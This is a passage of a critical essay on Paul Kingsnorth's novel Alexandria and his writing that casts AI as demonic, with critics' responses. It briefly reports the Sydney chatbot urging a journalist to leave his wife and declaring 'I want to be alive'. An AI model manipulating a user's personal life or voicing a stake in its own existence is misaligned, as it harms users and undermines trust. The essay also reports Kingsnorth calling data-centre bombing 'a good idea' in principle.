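In October 2020, the week the novel came out in the United States, Kingsnorth answered questions by email from Rod Dreher of The American Conservative. He didn't mention artificial intelligence, but he was worried about technologies for reviving extinct species, altering plants and animals and, most of all, remaking the human body. He said the novel is about the same question as C. S. Lewis's *The Abolition of Man*. Lewis predicted that human nature would be the last part of nature that humans would conquer, and asked who would then have won. Lewis feared that the winners would be a few people with power over everyone else, while in *Alexandria* the winner isn't human.

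The idea of limits connects Kingsnorth's environmentalism to his faith. He told Dreher that the early greens wanted limits to growth, pollution, population and consumption, whereas today's greens hope technology will solve the problems it has caused. He had only recently come to see limits as a spiritual question. In his view, believers learn to control their appetites and respect the bodies they have, but people who don't think God wants this of them see every limit as oppression. This is why he called uploading a "twisted echo" of the Christian story, one that promises eternal life to people who worship nothing greater than themselves.

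Kingsnorth's own life is hard to square with this theory, because he campaigned for limits for years before he believed in God. He told Dreher that a "religious sensibility" had driven his love of nature all along. That may be true of him, but if any self-restraint can count as hidden religion, nobody could disprove the theory.

By February 2022, nine months before ChatGPT's release, Kingsnorth had gone further. He told Tessa Carman, in *Following Christ in the Machine Age* (2025), that technology had become "quite demonic", and that he meant this literally. He also asked what Christians would do when artificial intelligence "really comes online".

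In that conversation he also described the novel's Order as a "future indigeneity", a tribe whose language comes from the land it lives on. K speaks modern English because Kingsnorth considers it "a machine language", with no place or history behind it. He said you would expect an artificial intelligence to speak that way, but the chatbot that impressed him a year later sounded nothing like K.

### Four questions about the internet

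Kingsnorth published the 2023 essay on Substack in two parts, "The Universal" and "The Neon God". The Free Press ran a shortened version, and another appeared in the Christian magazine Touchstone as *AI Demonic* (2023). In the Free Press version, Kingsnorth organises his argument around four questions:

1. Why does digital technology feel so revolutionary?
2. What impulse is making this happen?
3. What if it's not a metaphor?
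4. How do we live with this?

His main evidence on the first question is Sydney, a Microsoft chatbot that urged the journalist Kevin Roose to leave his wife and wrote "I want to be alive". To Kingsnorth, the transcript read like some being struggling to be born. Unlike K, who boasts of having no tastes or opinions, Sydney produced a long list of desires. But its makers had trained it on a huge amount of human writing, including many stories about machines that want to be free, so it is not surprising that it could produce another.

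He answers the second question with Marshall McLuhan's theory that every technology extends a human ability, as a club extends the fist and a wheel extends the legs. In 1964 McLuhan predicted that the last step would be a simulation of consciousness.

The third question leads Kingsnorth to the supernatural. The journalist Ezra Klein had asked AI developers why they were building something they feared, and concluded that many felt a duty to "usher this new form of intelligence into the world". Kingsnorth asks who is being ushered in. He finds a possible answer in the occultist Rudolf Steiner, who lectured in 1919 on the coming incarnation of Ahriman, a spirit of matter and cold calculation. In 1986 a computer scientist named David Black suggested that computers would be Ahriman's body. Kingsnorth says he doesn't accept Steiner's theology, but he describes something similar. He sees the internet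 as the nervous system of a body that is coming to life, with a mind growing out of everything people put into it.

This is the weakest step in the essay. "Usher" was Klein's word for what the developers had told him, and people also usher in new years and new eras, which do not exist beforehand. Kingsnorth told Tessa Carman that when a novel is going well, "something else is writing a book through you", but he did not conclude that a demon wrote *The Wake*. In a later interview quoted in Mere Orthodoxy's *AI and the Forces of Darkness*, he argued that anyone who believes in demons should expect them to work through technology, because it is the best way to get our attention. A Christian could accept that and still wonder why the argument applies to AI more than to television.

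Some of his facts are also doubtful. He wrote that over half of those developing AI saw at least a ten percent chance of it causing human extinction, but he took this from a presentation by Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin of the Center for Humane Technology, not from the poll itself. He also claimed that billions of people were using chatbots every day, but the number in 2023 was far lower. He wrote that ChatGPT had reached the "theory of mind" of a seven-year-old, and called this ability to understand what others think a key indicator of consciousness. Even if the comparison was fair, a program can predict what someone believes without having any experiences.

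### Wayland and Ahriman

In the novel, K, who tries to win people over to the enemy, Wayland, says that humans "called" Wayland more than they made him. By 2023 Kingsnorth had come to say much the same about AI in his own voice. Russell Moore's *Paul Kingsnorth on the Dark Powers Behind AI*, a podcast episode from Christianity Today, summarizes him as seeing AI "not as invention, but as invocation".

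In the essay, a mind acquires a body. The same thing happens in *Alexandria* if Rhys Laverty is right that Wayland used the machines to take the Earth as his body, although humans in the novel also give up theirs. Human minds feed the larger mind in both works, but people have to die to join it in the novel and only have to go online in the essay.

A bigger difference is that K has to ask for consent, whereas in the essay Kingsnorth writes, "Nobody has to consent. Nobody has to even know." This makes the threat more frightening, but it rules out a scene like Sfia's, in which someone hears the offer and turns it down.

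Wayland and Ahriman also differ in character. Wayland turns out to be something like the spirit of the Earth, and he admits his mistake. Ahriman sides with the machines against nature. Steiner's third power, besides Christ and Ahriman, was Lucifer, who draws people away from matter towards a bodiless "oneness". This describes the city well, so in Steiner's scheme the city and the computer belong to opposite powers. Kingsnorth uses these names loosely (he had called the web "Luciferic" in 2022), but the distinction is useful. Fear of losing one's body drives the novel, while fear that machines will take over the physical world drives the essay.

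By 2025 Kingsnorth was less sure what was arriving. In UnHerd's *Is artificial superintelligence the Antichrist?* (2025), Freddie Sayers asked him about the passage on a body coming to life, which he had kept in *Against the Machine*. Kingsnorth replied, "I'll stand by that", but said he didn't know whether the mind was the Antichrist, something demonic or something humans could make. He doubted that humans could create a mind at all. He called his view an intuition that he was not trying to prove.

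### How much should people refuse?

Kingsnorth's answer to his fourth question is technological ascesis, from a Greek word for self-discipline that Christians use for practices such as fasting. In its milder form, people set limits on their use of technology and keep to them. Kingsnorth has a basic phone, turns his computer off at weekends and avoids QR codes and sat navs. He told Sayers that he would never use an AI. In its stricter form, people smash their smartphones, leave the internet for good and build a community with others who have done the same. Adam Smith, a political philosopher who reviewed *Against the Machine* for Front Porch Republic, reports that Kingsnorth calls the two kinds of resister "cooked" and "raw".

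The Order looks like a raw community that has lasted for centuries, but its members were born long after Atlantis fell and never had phones to give up. They are keeping a rule they inherited. That rule is also stricter than anything Kingsnorth proposes, because it covers words as well as machines. Kingsnorth makes his living from words, many of them online. He told Tessa Carman that he would like to get the internet out of his house but had no idea how he would then feed his children.

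The novel also doesn't make strict refusal look safe. The Order is dwindling, and K gets to its members through desires they already have. Kingsnorth told Carman that "the Machine is in you", so moving to the country is no escape. In *The Neon God* he describes his shock on Mount Athos, the Greek monastic republic, when a monk pulled a smartphone out of his robes. Lay people with jobs and children will probably find it even harder to resist.

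The Amish may be a better model than the Order. Kingsnorth admires how they judge each machine by what it would do to their community and worship, accepting some and rejecting others. The Order has no way to make such judgments. It doesn't need one while there are no new machines, but its survivors will if anyone invents something useful.

Kingsnorth also told Sayers that bombing data centres would be "a good idea" if they were developing superhuman AI, though he said that he believes in non-violent direct action and that destroying a technology is justifiable only if nobody gets hurt. He thought bombing would not work in practice, because someone would build more data centres and the global digital system has no central computer to hit with a pickaxe. In the novel, Wayland's city apparently did have a centre, and an earthquake happened to destroy it.

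### Bodies and death in *Against the Machine*

According to Daniel Pinchbeck, Kingsnorth argues in *Against the Machine* that transhumanists treat biology as a prison to overcome rather than a fundamental part of being human. K had already made their case in the novel. In Mere Orthodoxy's *Imagining Life Outside the Machine*, Jeffrey Bilbro explains that Kingsnorth bases a healthy culture on the past, people, place and prayer, which the Machine replaces with science, the self, sex and the screen. When K lists what he is free of, he already names race, tribe, family, home and history, which covers all of these foundations except prayer.

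Smith sees an even closer match. In his summary, the Machine's creed is that suffering is meaningless, that frustrated desire is suffering, and that people must therefore accept any technology that relieves it. He says the Order hears the same story from Wayland's agents. That fits what K offers Lorenso, but K also wants to protect the Earth from people, an aim the Machine in the nonfiction lacks. In a passage quoted in Word on Fire's *Modernity and the Machine*, Kingsnorth lists wild nature among the things the Machine must destroy or transform to complete its conquest of the world.

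Kingsnorth's view of death has changed more than his view of the body. At the end of the novel, Wayland says that the Earth needs human minds in circulation, so death is part of how the world stays alive. In a 2025 essay quoted in Why Evolution Is True's *The Free Press touts faith again* (2025), Kingsnorth calls sickness and death consequences of humanity's pursuit of knowledge and power. He says that to get back to the garden, "we have to go through the cross". He told Carman that the Christian hope is for the dead to rise and the Earth to be remade, not for souls to escape to somewhere better.

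This gives him a stronger reason to reject the city, which offers no resurrection of the body. But it also brings him closer to the transhumanists, because they too think death is something wrong with the world that can be put right, though he disagrees with them about who can do it.

The blogger at Why Evolution Is True asks how Kingsnorth knows there is a God. Kingsnorth has never claimed to have proof. In *The Cross and the Machine* he says of Christianity that he "knew, suddenly, that it was true" and did not argue himself into it. This won't persuade a sceptic, who can get more from Sfia's argument about limits because that argument does not depend on a resurrection.

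### Is "the Machine" too vague to test?

In the passage that Word on Fire quotes, Kingsnorth defines the Machine as an intersection of money, state power and manipulative technologies that wages war on roots and limits. That definition is specific enough to dispute, but Charles Carman, in *The Cassandra of 'The Machine'* (The New Atlantis, 2026), finds that Kingsnorth also calls the Machine a tendency within us, a new god and the liberal "anticulture", and traces it to the serpent in Eden. Carman says some of these grand claims are "too vague to call either correct or incorrect". He asks who isn't part of the Machine if ambition and the desire for control are signs of it.

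In his Philosophy Now article, *Against the Machine by Paul Kingsnorth*, Charles Repp adds that the argument is inconsistent, because Kingsnorth says the Machine began in modern times but then finds it in ancient Egypt, and attacks cars but praises his own VW bus. Repp's more serious complaint is that Kingsnorth recommends a "moral economy" of local communities without explaining when or where one existed.

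Smith gives a partial answer about Egypt in his review. He says "the Machine" could mean what fallen human beings always do, or what happens when a society denies that they are fallen. He thinks Kingsnorth means the second. The temptation would then be ancient, but the modern West would be unusual in having given up the story that once restrained it. This reading makes the history more consistent, but it will probably convince only people who already believe in the Fall.

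Bilbro defends Kingsnorth by saying that he can be imprecise because he is looking for something deeper, through images and stories. That is a good excuse for leaving Wayland mysterious in a novel, but it is little help to someone deciding whether to give up her phone.

Carman offers a better defence. He compares Kingsnorth to a woman in an Agatha Christie story who suspects that someone is slowly poisoning her. Hercule Poirot finds the case interesting but waits a day before acting, and by then she is dead. Carman concludes that people may have to act before they are certain. But the woman had noticed that she sometimes got better when a particular person was away, and Kingsnorth's claims about screens allow the same kind of check. Although researchers can't find out whether a demon was involved, they can test whether people who give up smartphones improve, as they should if the phones do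 as much harm as Kingsnorth says.

Kingsnorth told Sayers that over the next five years, either AI would prove to be a bubble or people would enter "very uncharted territory". AI has kept advancing since then, but successful ordinary engineering would also produce powerful AI. This rough test could therefore show that he was right to take AI seriously, but not that anything is arriving through it.

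### From the Lady to Christ

The religion in *Alexandria* resembles the Wicca Kingsnorth was leaving more than the Christianity he was about to join. In *The Cross and the Machine* he says he took up Zen at forty, practised it for five or six years and then joined a coven of Wiccans, modern pagans who worship a great goddess and a horned god. The Order's Lady resembles that goddess, and he was probably in the coven around the time he was writing the novel or soon afterwards. Then he dreamed of Jesus, fell violently ill just before a ritual, and became a Christian at a concert at his son's music school, where he was overcome with love for everyone in the room.

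Smith nevertheless calls the novel "a Christian story through and through". It has a tempter and people who resist him, but nobody in the Order expects a saviour. Kingsnorth's belief that people should obey something greater than themselves survived his conversion. The Order obeys the Lady, and in the 2021 essay Kingsnorth says that true freedom is to give up your own will and follow God's.

K argues at length in the novel, but the 2023 essay gives the other side only a few short quotations, such as the futurist Ray Kurzweil's answer when asked whether God exists, "Not yet." The essay explains what is frightening about these people but not what they hope to do for anyone who is ill or poor. The Free Press made up for this by publishing, the day before the essay, the investor Marc Andreessen's case that AI will save the world.

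Charles Carman noticed a similar problem in *Against the Machine*, where even Kingsnorth's allies seem to agree with him too much. For example, Kingsnorth relies on Iain McGilchrist's theory that modern people have let the analytical left half of the brain take over. But McGilchrist also praises reason, science and civilisation, and Carman wishes Kingsnorth had discussed this difference.

Pinchbeck compares Kingsnorth with Nick Land, an accelerationist philosopher, who wants technological change to go faster. Both men believe that some autonomous entity is using people to make itself a body, but Pinchbeck calls Land Kingsnorth's "polar opposite". A long argument between them would have been close to the one K has with Sfia, with Land in K's role. Kingsnorth told Tessa Carman in 2022 that if he ever wrote another novel, he would aim to write like Dostoevsky, whose debates about faith do not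 require the reader to be a Christian.
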